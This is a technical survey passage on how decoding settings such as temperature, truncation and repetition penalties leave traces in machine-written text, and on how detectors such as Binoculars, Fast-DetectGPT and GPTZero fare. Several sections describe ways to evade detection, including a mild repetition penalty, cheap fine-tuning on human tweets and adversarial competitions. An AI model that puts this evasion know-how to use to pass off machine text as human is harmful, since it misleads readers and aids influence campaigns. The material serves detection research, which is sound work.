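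A provider can spoil the estimates by adding noise. When the researchers replaced each token with another probable one 10% of the time, their estimate of a temperature of 0.9 rose to 1.07. The text's perplexity at that temperature rose only slightly.

The two methods suit different observers. Ippolito and colleagues need fewer queries and can find k without any probabilities, but their estimate of p depends on a borrowed model. Naseh and colleagues get much better estimates by using the right model's probabilities, which are no longer available for many commercial systems. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) notes that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude don't provide them, and suggests estimating each probability from repeated samples:

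p̂(y) = (number of samples in which y comes next) / (number of samples)

Estimating token probabilities by repeated sampling is slow. Drawing 1,000 samples at each position of a 100-token text would take 100,000 queries, and a token with a probability of 0.1% would still fail to appear 37% of the time. The estimates also can't replace the probabilities that Naseh and colleagues used, because the samples have already passed through the decoding rule. They therefore give the probabilities after the rule is applied (p′ᵢ), not before (pᵢ).

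### Temperature from a single text

An observer who has the model can estimate the temperature without any queries to the original system. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, runs the finished text through a model and finds the temperature that would have made the text most probable. Let zₜ be the score of the token that actually occurs at step t, and zₜⱼ the score of each possible token j. The log-likelihood of the text at temperature T is

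L(T) = Σₜ [zₜ/T − ln Σⱼ exp(zₜⱼ/T)]

Its derivative compares the observed scores with the average score the model would produce at that temperature:

dL/dT = (1/T²) Σₜ (E[zₜⱼ | T] − zₜ)

At the best estimate the derivative is zero, so the two totals are equal:

Σₜ zₜ = Σₜ E[zₜⱼ | T]

The expected score falls as the temperature rises, because flattening the distribution makes low-scoring tokens more likely. So exactly one temperature usually fits a given score.

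Suppose a system completes "Tomorrow will be" ten times, giving *sunny* seven times, *cold* twice and *wet* once. The average score of these answers is 3.05. The toy model's expected score is 2.73 at a temperature of 1 and 3.07 at 0.5, so the estimated temperature is about 0.52. Ten tokens are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Mikhaylovskiy tested the method on small and medium-sized open models, using ten 200-token texts at each temperature from nearly 0 to 2.4, without truncation. When the same model generated and scored the text, the estimate was usually close to the true value. It was systematically wrong at low temperatures, because a model produces the same text at 0.1 as at 0.2. It was also wrong at high temperatures, which Mikhaylovskiy could not explain.

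Scoring with a different model worked only for some pairs. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated one another's temperatures reasonably well, but estimates from Gemma and Phi models often had little or no relation to the actual temperature. Some fine-tuned models, especially those trained to reason, consistently overestimated the temperature. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to their narrower distributions. A model that concentrates probability on a few words assigns low probability to many of another model's choices, and the calculation can account for those choices only by raising the temperature.

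A human-written text has no true temperature, but the same equation can still be used to estimate one. Mikhaylovskiy used the base version of Qwen3-14B, the most accurate estimator, on 300 texts from each of nine collections. The average estimates were close to 1, ranging from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news. Mikhaylovskiy interprets the gap between jokes and code as a sign that creative writing needs a flatter distribution. The other collections don't fit this interpretation well, since mathematical word problems averaged 1.09 and poetry only 1.01.

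A low estimated temperature would be more suspicious in some kinds of text than in others. By these figures, an estimate of 0.7 would lie more than five standard deviations below the average for Wikipedia articles, but only about one and a half below the average for Python code, where the estimates vary much more. Machine text sampled at a temperature near 1 might not stand out at all.

### A detector built on temperature

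Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025), in *TempTest*, turned the effect of temperature into a detector. For each text they compare two explanations, that a model generated it by pure sampling or that the same model generated it at a lower temperature T. With P for the text's probability under pure sampling and Q for its probability at temperature T, the score per token is

score = (1/n) · (ln P − ln Q)

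A negative score favours the lower temperature over pure sampling. For the ten weather forecasts, the score for T = 0.5 is about −0.12, which favours that temperature by about 3.5 to 1.

The detector uses both a text's log-likelihood and the sums the software divides by when it rescales the probabilities at a lower temperature. Each sum is large where one token dominates and small where many are plausible, so dividing by it changes which texts the system favours. Two texts can have the same log-likelihood but very different sums, and predictability alone does not capture this difference.

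Kempton and colleagues tested the method on texts of 50 tokens from five open models at a temperature of 0.8. With the right model and temperature, the mean AUROC was 0.945, compared with 0.936 for Fast-DetectGPT, the best competing method, and 0.813 for log-likelihood alone. Guessing the wrong temperature hardly changed the AUROC unless the guess was exactly 1, at which P and Q are identical and the AUROC drops to 0.5. When they scored Llama 3.1 text with other models, the mean fell to 0.815. On texts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the mean was 0.79 with one scoring model and 0.69 with another.

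Kempton and colleagues' detector relies on human text looking more like pure sampling than like text generated at a low temperature. They have no theoretical explanation for this and appeal to the intuition that people don't choose words the way a decoding rule does. Mikhaylovskiy's later finding that human writing has a temperature close to 1 is consistent with this.

Their method supports the decoding view in one important respect. Better models may weaken detectors that rely on a model's mistakes, but pure sampling will still differ from sampling at a lower temperature, however good the model becomes. If a model matched human writing perfectly, comparing P and Q would be the best possible test for text sampled at a known temperature.

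However, the trace depends on the decoding rule. Kempton and colleagues found only a very small signal from nucleus sampling, and they consider a decline in the use of temperature and top-k sampling the main threat to their method. They also warn that a widely used Hugging Face library applied top-k sampling with k = 50 by default. At least three detection papers had mistakenly reported results for k = 50 as results for pure sampling.

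### Telling the decoder from the model

All these estimates of temperature and p depend on knowing what the model would have done without the decoding rule. If the reference is wrong, a narrow model can pass for a strict decoder. For temperature the confusion can be complete. The rule uses the scores only in the form zᵢ/T, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature:

exp(2zᵢ/1) = exp(zᵢ/0.5)

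If post-training doubled all of a base model's scores, pure sampling from the assistant would give exactly the same distribution as sampling from the base model at temperature 0.5. The two cases would be impossible to tell apart from any amount of text. Kempton and colleagues' detector, using the base model, would classify the assistant's text as sampled at a low temperature.

In practice, post-training changes scores unevenly, which allows a partial test for it. If only the temperature differs from the base model, the ratio formula should give the same T for every pair of tokens and every prompt. A T that varies between prompts would suggest that training or another decoding rule also changed the distribution.

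*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) asked base and aligned (post-trained) models for random numbers. The researchers raised each aligned model's temperature until its choice of a single number was at least as spread out as the base model's. This controls for how concentrated the distribution is, so any remaining difference must lie in which numbers the model prefers. In sequences, the aligned models still weren't random, partly because they avoided repeating a number. A repetition penalty would have a similar effect, so someone who saw only the sequences might attribute the pattern to the decoder.

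Truncation is different in principle because it gives some tokens zero probability, which the softmax never does. But a finite number of queries can't distinguish an impossible answer from a very rare one. Six numbers never appeared in ChatGPT's 115 rolls, which shows only that their combined probability was below about 2.6%, with 95% confidence. If the model itself had given them a combined probability of 1.2%, pure sampling would still have missed all six about a quarter of the time.

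Later models do favour certain numbers, even when asked for a random one. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o always chose 7 at temperature 0 and still chose it about 40% of the time at 1.5. Temperature can't have created this preference, because it divides every option's score by the same number, which leaves equal scores equal. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) likewise found that models favoured the same few numbers at every temperature.

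The estimate of 0.81 for ChatGPT is hard to interpret because OpenAI had given ChatGPT extensive post-training and the reference probabilities came from other models. The figure may partly measure how much narrower ChatGPT's answers were than those of the closest GPT-3 version. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that the missing numbers could have other causes. They also note that a provider might store and reuse responses, which would look like greedy decoding, or divide queries among several models that each decode greedily, which would look like top-k sampling.

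If a system gives exactly 40 different nouns for one prompt and exactly 40 different adverbs for an unrelated one, however many times someone asks, top-k sampling is a much more likely explanation than training. Nucleus sampling doesn't produce a fixed count like this, so k is easier to infer from the output than p.

To separate the two causes properly, an examiner needs the assistant's probabilities from before the decoding rule was applied. If the assistant gave each of the six missing numbers a probability of 3%, their absence from 115 rolls would be practically impossible without truncation. If it gave each 0.2%, their absence would be unsurprising even without truncation. The base model's probabilities are not a substitute, because they predate post-training.

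An examiner who controlled the settings could also switch the system to pure sampling and see whether the missing numbers returned. Downloadable models allow both tests, while the leading commercial models now generally allow neither. With the weights, the settings and the sampling seed, an examiner could even check individual tokens, because sampling from the same distribution with the same seed always gives the same token (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025).

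## Whether the trace survives changed settings and evasion

Detectors that work without training examples generally rely on machines choosing probable words more often than people do. This tendency depends largely on the decoding rule, which anyone running a downloadable model can change by adjusting a single number. Some changes make these detectors rate machine text as more human than human writing.

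### How likelihood-based detectors score a text

The simplest detector scores a text by its average log-probability per token and treats a high score, which means low perplexity, as a sign of machine authorship. But text about an unusual subject can score low whoever writes it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 responding to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A scoring model that doesn't see the request assigns the response a very low probability, so the detector classifies it as human writing. Later methods try to correct for this by comparing the text with alternatives.

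Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare a text x with slightly rewritten versions x̃, in which a second model has replaced about 15% of the words:

d(x) = ln P(x) − average of ln P(x̃)

DetectGPT is based on the hypothesis that a model's own text sits near a peak of the probability the model assigns, so most rewrites make it less likely, while rewriting a person's text can raise or lower its probability. On news articles from five models, this method had a mean AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for log-likelihood alone. Its drawback is that it requires making and scoring about a hundred rewrites of every text.

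Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoid the rewriting. They keep the text fixed and compare each token with the others that the model could have chosen at the same point:

d(x) = (ln P(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities that the model's own choices would have had. The method was 340 times faster and raised the mean AUROC on five open models from 0.955 to 0.989. Bao and colleagues argue that a model learns the collective habits of writers, whereas an individual chooses words to express a particular meaning and so has no special preference for probable ones.

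Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by its "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising the two models find each other's predictions:

B(x) = ln PPL(x) / ln X-PPL(x)

An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if the writer's choices were ordinary for that subject. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the 0.901 threshold under which Binoculars flags a text as machine-generated.

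All four methods therefore expect machine text to be less surprising than human text, either outright or relative to its context.

### What the score has to do with temperature

The earlier weather example shows how easily a change in temperature can break this expectation. The model's choices have an average surprise of 1.27 under pure sampling, 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5, and 1.59 at a temperature of 2. If people choose words with the model's original probabilities, their average is also 1.27, so machine text is less surprising than human text at the low temperature and more surprising at the high one.

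Fast-DetectGPT's score is closely related to the temperature estimate in the previous section. When a single model supplies all the probabilities, the numerator of the score is

ln P(x) − μ = Σₜ (zₜ − E[zₜⱼ | T = 1])

Mikhaylovskiy looks for the temperature at which this kind of difference is zero. A score of zero therefore means a temperature of 1 fits the text best, while a positive score points to a lower temperature and a negative score to a higher one.

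Bao and colleagues report scores close to 0 for human text and around 3 for machine text. The human scores agree with Mikhaylovskiy's finding that human writing has an estimated temperature near 1. But text that a model produces by pure sampling should average 0 when the same model scores it, so something probably narrowed the choice of tokens in the machine texts, possibly the default top-k filter that Kempton and colleagues warned about.

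In early tests, changing the decoding settings did little to weaken likelihood-based detectors. Mitchell and colleagues found that truncation made detection slightly easier on average. On news articles, the AUROC of plain log-likelihood rose from 0.83 under what they describe as unmodified sampling to 0.87 with top-k sampling (k = 40) and 0.92 with top-p sampling (p = 0.96). If the same default filter was active in the 0.83 baseline, the true effect of truncation would be larger.

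When Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) varied the temperature in *DetectLLM*, the AUROC of log-likelihood rose from 0.815 at a temperature of 1 to 0.900 at 0.9 and 0.987 at 0.5. DetectGPT's stayed between 0.86 and 0.90, so log-likelihood, the simpler method, did better at low temperatures. These results support the view that decoding leaves the trace, but every setting in the two papers either left the model's token probabilities unchanged or made its output more predictable.

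### Thirty-seven settings

Dubois and colleagues also tested settings that make text less predictable. They took 2,000 human texts across 11 domains from the RAID collection and had the base model Llama-3.2-3B write a counterpart to each under 37 settings: pure sampling, and six values each of temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, nucleus, locally typical and eta sampling. To give Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT the best possible conditions, they scored the texts with the generating model and its instruction-tuned version.

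The table shows a selection of the results. Human texts had a mean perplexity of 14.3.

| Setting | Perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 107.6 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 547 | 0.016 | 0.477 |
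| Top-k, k = 10 | 5.0 | 0.992 | 0.920 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.994 | 0.953 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 19.7 | 0.870 | 0.836 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0001 | 17.4 | 0.767 | 0.780 |

Binoculars is nearly perfect when the text is much more predictable than human writing and nearly always wrong when the text is much less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.9 to 1.1 is enough to take the detector from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong.

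Perplexity explains most of the pattern in these failures, although Dubois and colleagues conclude that it is not the best predictor. They base this on its correlation with the AUROC of Binoculars, which was only −0.46, compared with −0.91 for the scoring model's average entropy. But a few settings have perplexities in the thousands, which distorts an ordinary correlation. When the researchers correlated ranks instead, perplexity reached −0.94 and entropy −0.98.

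The mean perplexities are rough. Locally typical sampling had a mean of 6.5 at τ = 0.8, 307 at τ = 0.9 and 19.7 at τ = 0.95. A gradual change in τ is unlikely to cause such a jump, so a few broken texts probably did.

### Why a small repetition penalty has a large effect

A repetition penalty of 1.05 sounds negligible, but it raised perplexity from 38 under pure sampling to 108. The formula suggests why. Dividing a positive score zᵢ by θ lowers it by zᵢ(1 − 1/θ), so the token's odds against an unpenalised alternative fall by a factor of

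exp(zᵢ(1 − 1/θ))

For a token with a score of 20, a repetition penalty of 1.05 cuts the odds by a factor of 2.6, and a penalty of 1.2 cuts them by a factor of 28. After a few hundred words, the tokens that have already appeared include *the*, *of* and the full stop, so the penalty makes the model less likely to use the tokens that grammatical sentences most often require.

The same θ can also be mild for one model and severe for another. Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes how much dividing by θ removes. OpenAI's presence penalty avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any token that has appeared, so that token's odds fall by the same factor whatever its score was (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024, *RAID*).

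### Reversed scores and lost signals

An AUROC near 0 means that a detector separates the texts in the wrong direction, so anyone who knew this could reverse the score and turn an AUROC of 0.01 into 0.99. An AUROC near 0.5 is worse, because the detector performs close to chance even if the score is reversed.

By this standard, the repetition penalty reverses Binoculars' ranking of human and machine text, but mostly leaves Fast-DetectGPT unable to tell the two apart, with an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.52. Dubois and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT's scores for human text and penalised machine text overlapped almost completely.

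They suggest giving Binoculars a second threshold, so that it flags texts with unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. This would recover much of the signal, though less than a threshold for high scores alone, because the two thresholds have to share the permitted false positives. At a penalty of 1.10, the reversed score has an AUROC of 0.982. If the scores formed bell curves of equal width, a detector that looked only for high scores would catch about 74% of these texts at a 1% false-positive rate. With half of the false positives reserved for low scores, it would catch about 65%. A two-sided detector would flag people who write unusually as well as those who write predictably.

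A second threshold helps less when machine text is about as predictable as human writing. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.767 on text generated with eta sampling at ε = 0.0001. Under the same assumption, it would catch about 10% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Eta sampling uses a probability floor, and Garcés Arias and colleagues found that this kind of rule also made Qwen2-7B's text harder to detect.

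Dubois and colleagues also tried replacing the main scoring model with an equal mixture of all 37 decoding rules. This improved most results slightly, but it helped too little to be useful in the difficult cases. At a temperature of 1.1, for example, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.020 to 0.034.

Training a classifier worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on human texts and machine texts generated with particular settings. The table shows its accuracy on new texts, where guessing would give 50%.

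| Training texts | Temperature below 1 | Pure sampling | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 68% | 94% |
| Pure sampling | 88% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 87% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 70% | 98% | 96% | 57% |
| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

A classifier trained only on penalised text did little better than guessing on nucleus-sampled text, and one trained on low-temperature text often missed penalised text. Training on a mixture of the settings gave at least 95% accuracy on each of them. The penalised texts that Fast-DetectGPT could not separate from human writing therefore still contained plenty of evidence that a machine wrote them.

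However, the classifier had also learned features specific to the human texts in its training data. When the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, average accuracy fell to 72%. Retraining can cover new decoding settings fairly easily, but a detector also has to recognise text as human when the writer wasn't in its training data, and mistakes there lead to false accusations.

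### Whether the text is still readable

A setting that defeats a detector matters little if it produces nonsense. In examples from Dubois and colleagues, a temperature of 1.2 turned a scientific abstract into a jumble of broken words and code. They judged that text generated at a temperature of 0.9, or with p close to 1, could pass for genuine.

The penalty of 1.05 is a more serious case. The example the researchers print is recognisably an abstract about image segmentation, but it contains an invented word, "constraintigraph", and drifts into odd claims. They say stronger penalties often produce nonsense. These are their impressions, as nobody rated the texts systematically.

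Some newer models also leave little room to raise the temperature above 1. In *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek R1 at 1.1, the highest temperature at which they found it still gave sensible text.

So the largest reversals come mainly from text that a reader would reject anyway. Settings that produced vocabulary about as varied as people's cause a smaller but more practical problem. For three of these settings, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.92 (k = 100), 0.87 (τ = 0.95) and 0.77 (eta sampling at ε = 0.0001). Under the bell-curve assumption, it would catch between 10% and 36% of those texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

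### The RAID benchmark

The Llama experiment used one small base model. RAID, the benchmark that supplied the experiment's human texts, covers 11 models, including GPT-4 and several other assistants. Dugan and colleagues generated text by greedy decoding and by pure sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty of 1.2 where the model allowed it. They then tested 12 detectors, with thresholds intended to flag 5% of human texts.

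Every category of detector did better on greedy text than on sampled text. The penalty lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points with either decoding rule. The table gives the best and worst results on news articles for the five strongest detectors in that genre.

| Detector | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 100% (GPT-4, greedy) | 0.1% (Mistral, sampling with penalty) |
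| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% (GPT-4, greedy) | 0% (MPT, sampling with penalty) |
| Originality | 100% (ChatGPT, sampling) | 14% (MPT, greedy with penalty) |
| RADAR | 100% (GPT-2, greedy) | 40.3% (Mistral, sampling with penalty) |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 100% (GPT-2, greedy) | 6.7% (GPT-4, sampling) |

The model changes along with the decoding rule in each row, so the rule alone can't account for the whole fall. But the two lowest figures show that the detectors' scores had reversed. A detector with no information would flag about 5% of machine texts, the same share as for human texts. Binoculars flagged 0.1% and Fast-DetectGPT none, so they must have rated nearly all of these texts as more human than the typical human article.

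The greedy results with a penalty are more troubling than those for sampling, because Keskar and colleagues designed the penalty for near-greedy decoding. With pure sampling, the penalty pushes a model that already makes improbable choices towards even less probable ones. Originality, a commercial detector, caught only 14% of the articles MPT wrote using greedy decoding with the penalty. However, Dugan and colleagues didn't ask readers to rate the texts, and a θ of 1.2 may be too strong for MPT.

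In RAID, only the open models offered this penalty, so half of their texts were generated with it, but none of GPT-4's or ChatGPT's were. If a detector's average is higher on closed models, that may be partly because their decoding settings made the text easier to detect.

Researchers still use RAID. *WaveDetect* (2026), which presents a newer detector, lists RAID's settings as greedy decoding, pure sampling and sampling with a penalty of 1.2. None of these settings uses truncation or an intermediate temperature, so a detector could do well on RAID and still have the weaknesses that appear across the 37 settings.

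### Deliberate evasion

Someone who wants to avoid detection can alter the text as well as the settings, and the effect depends heavily on the detector. In RAID, automatic paraphrasing lowered the detection rate of a detector based on token ranks from 62.6% to 47.2%, but raised Originality's from 85.0% to 96.7%. In *EASE* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive form of sampling cut mean detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 65.5% to 33.9% on Qwen3-8B, while perplexity rose from 4.2 to 7.8.

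In the annual PAN and ELOQUENT competitions, PAN participants build detectors and ELOQUENT participants submit machine texts meant to fool them. In 2025, according to Bevendorff and colleagues, the best of 24 detectors had a mean score of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for the organisers' best baseline. The most successful set of evasive texts scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 means fooling every detector every time, so the average detector misjudged most of the texts in that set.

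Defenders mainly respond to evasion by retraining their detectors. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, reproduced the winning evasion method of 2025 with four recent models. It fooled a detector trained on PAN's data between 57% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. After they trained a detector on examples of altered text, the method succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

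Retraining the detector to catch altered text may have made it worse at catching ordinary output. The researchers report that the altered text was 50 to 74 percentage points less likely than ordinary output to fool the retrained detector. If both figures use the same measure, the detector missed about half to three-quarters of the models' ordinary text. They present the gap as a failure of the evasion method and don't discuss what it implies for unaltered text.

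Machine text in a style far from the training data also still evaded detection. A retrained detector classified one such set as human about 80% of the time. The researchers expected adding around 1,000 human passages in a similar style to reduce this to 20% or less, but the rate rose slightly, to 85%. This may be because they added the style only to the human examples, which could teach a detector to treat that style as a sign of a human author. Adding machine texts in the same style as well would be a fairer test of retraining.

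Other detectors trained on PAN's original data, which includes a lot of older fiction, missed only about 19% of the same texts. But the retrained detector caught some that they missed. Combining detectors with different training data might catch some of the texts that a single detector misses, although each additional detector adds its own false positives.

Imitating the human examples in the training data succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. Galat and Rizoiu suggest that imitation changes a model's vocabulary and grammar but not the underlying pattern of token probabilities. If they are right, some trace of the model or its decoding survives a deliberate change of style. They didn't vary the decoding rule, so their experiment can't show whether the trace comes from the model or the decoding.

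The *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes detecting machine-generated text as still a challenge, especially across different kinds of text and when a model's style is disguised.

### Who can change the settings

The leading commercial services have largely withdrawn the temperature and top-p controls, so changed settings are mainly a problem with downloadable models. Most people who use an assistant leave whatever trace the provider's settings produce.

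The multiplicative repetition penalty was never widely available on closed models. When Dugan and colleagues built RAID in late 2023, the closed models offered only presence and frequency penalties. Dubois and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which these two penalties helped text evade OpenAI's own now-discontinued detector more than the company's other settings did.

Fixed settings make detection easier, but a provider can change its decoding rule without telling anyone. A detector trained on the old output might then do worse for no visible reason. People who want to avoid detection can also switch to a downloadable model, so the traces are likely to be most stable among users who aren't trying to avoid it.

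### A test at fixed error rates and fixed quality

Most existing experiments compare detectors by AUROC, which Hans and colleagues found was often uncorrelated with the detection rate when the false positive rate was below 1%. None of the experiments shows that the texts that escape detection are as good as the ones that are caught.

A better test would first set each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of human texts, taken from sources that played no part in its training. Readers who didn't know the settings would then rate the machine texts. Let D(s) be the detection rate for setting s, and let Q(s) be the readers' average rating. The important figure is the lowest detection rate among settings that still produce acceptable text:

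D_min = min D(s) over all settings with Q(s) ≥ q

Here q could be the average rating of text generated with the model's default settings. A temperature of 1.3 would then not count as successful evasion, but a mild repetition penalty would if readers found nothing wrong with the text.

The researchers should report D_min for each detector as sold, with a second threshold, and after retraining on mixed settings. If D_min were low at first but high after retraining, the trace would have survived and the original detector would have been poorly suited to detecting it. If D_min stayed near 1% even after retraining, some readable text would carry no usable trace.

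The number of human texts also matters. With 1,000 of them, a 1% false-positive rate means about ten mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. At the 0.01% rate that Hans and colleagues use, it would take at least 10,000 texts to expect even one mistake.

Dubois and colleagues have published their texts and code, so other researchers could set the thresholds and collect ratings without generating new text. That would cover only one base model, so they would need to add assistant models to learn about the text most people encounter. Greedy decoding with a mild penalty would be the most informative setting to add.

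## How further training erodes, adds or passes on the trace

Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, whereas changing a decoding setting does not. Training on human text can remove the patterns that detectors rely on, while training on machine text can build another system's decoding artifacts into the model. New model releases also produce text that was not available when existing detectors were built.

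### Fine-tuning on tweets

A short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, can be enough to hide an assistant's text from a commercial detector. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics, from before March 2022. Four assistants each wrote a tweet with the same subject and stance as each original. The researchers fine-tuned each assistant on either 800 or 2,000 unrelated human tweets and had it write the set again. The fine-tuning took between ten minutes and about three hours per model, cost between 3 cents and $26, and didn't involve a detector.

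The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine tweets, where guessing would give 50%. The trained classifier is a RoBERTa model that learned from tweets by the same generator it was tested on.

| Generator | GPTZero, original | GPTZero, after 2,000 tweets | Trained classifier, original | Trained classifier, after 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82.2% | 49.8% | 99.0% | 83.8% |
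| Llama-3-8B | 91.2% | 49.9% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.1% | 49.9% | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 49.4% | 99.9% | 71.6% |

GPTZero fell to chance on every model. The trained classifier still did much better than guessing, so the tweets contained evidence that GPTZero didn't use. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier's detection rate fell from nearly 100% to as little as 13%.

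The classifier also needed training text from the exact model it was meant to detect. When trained on tweets from the original assistants, it was right only 50% to 56% of the time on tweets from the fine-tuned versions. Accuracy dropped even when the training text came from a closely related model. On tweets from the small Llama model fine-tuned with 800 tweets, accuracy was 86% after training on that model's own text and 78% after training on text from the version fine-tuned with 2,000. Anyone running an influence campaign would probably keep their model private, so a defender would not have training text from it or from a close variant.

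### Why the assistant's habits disappear

Training raises the probability of each token that actually comes next. Let hᵢ be the share of cases in which the writers of the training text chose token i in a given context, and pᵢ the model's probability for it. On average, each training step pushes the token's score in proportion to the difference:

change in zᵢ ∝ hᵢ − pᵢ

The push stops only when the model's probabilities match the writers' choices. In the weather example, post-training had raised *sunny* to 0.97 and left *cold* at 0.02. If writers in the new training text choose these words 50% and 25% of the time, *sunny* gets a downward push of 0.47 and *cold* an upward push of 0.23. Fine-tuning on human text therefore spreads out the probability that post-training had concentrated. The match is never exact, because a real network can't adjust every context separately.

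Fine-tuning also replaces the assistant's style with that of the people who wrote the new text. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets nearly always had a higher share of emojis than human tweets, but afterward the shares were almost equal. The fine-tuned models also used swear words about as often as people did.

If GPTZero relies mainly on assistant style, it should fail on such text, as it did on base models. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) likewise found that GPTZero was far worse at detecting text from models without chat training, and suggested that it had overfitted to chat models.

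The decoder still leaves its own trace after fine-tuning. Suppose a fine-tuned model matched the distribution of human tweets perfectly, and the decoder excluded the least likely tokens, together holding 5% of the probability, at each step. About 21% of 30-token human tweets would contain no excluded token (0.95³⁰), compared with all machine tweets. A tweet with no excluded token would therefore favour machine authorship by about 5 to 1, and ten such tweets from one account would favour it by millions to one if the choices were independent. But the examiner would need the fine-tuned model to work out which tokens the decoder excluded.

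Dawkins and colleagues' results suggest that some trace of this kind may survive fine-tuning. They ran Fast-DetectGPT using the generating model's own probabilities. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.75 before fine-tuning and about 0.80 afterwards. When the original Llama scored the fine-tuned model's tweets instead, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.72.

However, the surviving evidence may not come from decoding. The paper's description of how the tweets were generated doesn't include a temperature or truncation setting. The models also trained on their few tweets five times, which could have made them overfit and assign unusually low probabilities to other people's tweets. In both Llama sizes, the version trained on fewer tweets was easier to detect this way, which is consistent with overfitting.

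### How a missing tail moves into the weights

Training on machine text can instead make a decoding artifact permanent. Suppose a teacher model's probabilities for the word after "Tomorrow will be" exactly match the human ones: 0.50 for *sunny*, 0.25 for *cold*, 0.15 for *wet*, 0.07 for *mild* and 0.03 for *loud*. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 keeps the first four, which total 0.97, and rescales them to 0.52, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.07. A student model then trains on the teacher's output.

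In 1,000 continuations, people would write *loud* about 30 times, but the teacher never does because its decoder removes the word at every step. The word's share hᵢ is therefore zero, so every training step lowers the student's score for it. The softmax can't give the word a probability of exactly zero, but with enough training the student's weights make it so unlikely that the student hardly ever produces it, even under pure sampling with no truncation rule.

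What happens if a third model trains on the student's output depends on the rule. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 would remove nothing more here, because the least likely surviving word, *mild*, has a probability of 0.07, and the rule cuts a token only if it can afford to lose that much. Top-k sampling with a fixed k would also keep the same words. A low temperature, by contrast, compounds. If each model learned its predecessor's output perfectly, nine rounds at a temperature of 0.9 would have the same effect as a single temperature of

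0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

and the probability of *sunny* would rise from 0.50 to 0.82.

### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated text can eventually ruin a model, a process that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The model first loses information about rare events, and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

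The researchers attribute this to errors that build up over the generations, mainly because each training set is finite. A token with probability q is missing from M random samples with a probability of

(1 − q)ᴹ

With q = 0.03, the chance that *loud* never appears is about 5% in 100 samples and practically zero in 1,000. More data therefore solves the problem for any one token, although rarer tokens need more of it. More data doesn't help with truncation, which removes the token from every sample.

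In their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, and trained the next model on that. Perplexity on the original test text rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. When they kept a random 10% of the human text in each round, the loss was minor. They generated all the text with beam search, which distorts a model's probabilities more than most decoding rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated training from that of decoding.

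Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, varied the decoding rule. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a newer small model, on Wikipedia text. In each of the next nine rounds, they fine-tuned the original model again using only the previous round's output. The table gives the diversity of the output (human text scores 89) and the model's perplexity on human text, which started at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2.

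| Rule | GPT-2: diversity | GPT-2: final perplexity | SmolLM2: diversity | SmolLM2: final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 95 → 100 | 58.6 | 91 → 92 | 14.8 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 88 → 25 | 44.6 | 83 → 24 | 23.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 85 → 70 | 48.4 | 83 → 57 | 19.0 |
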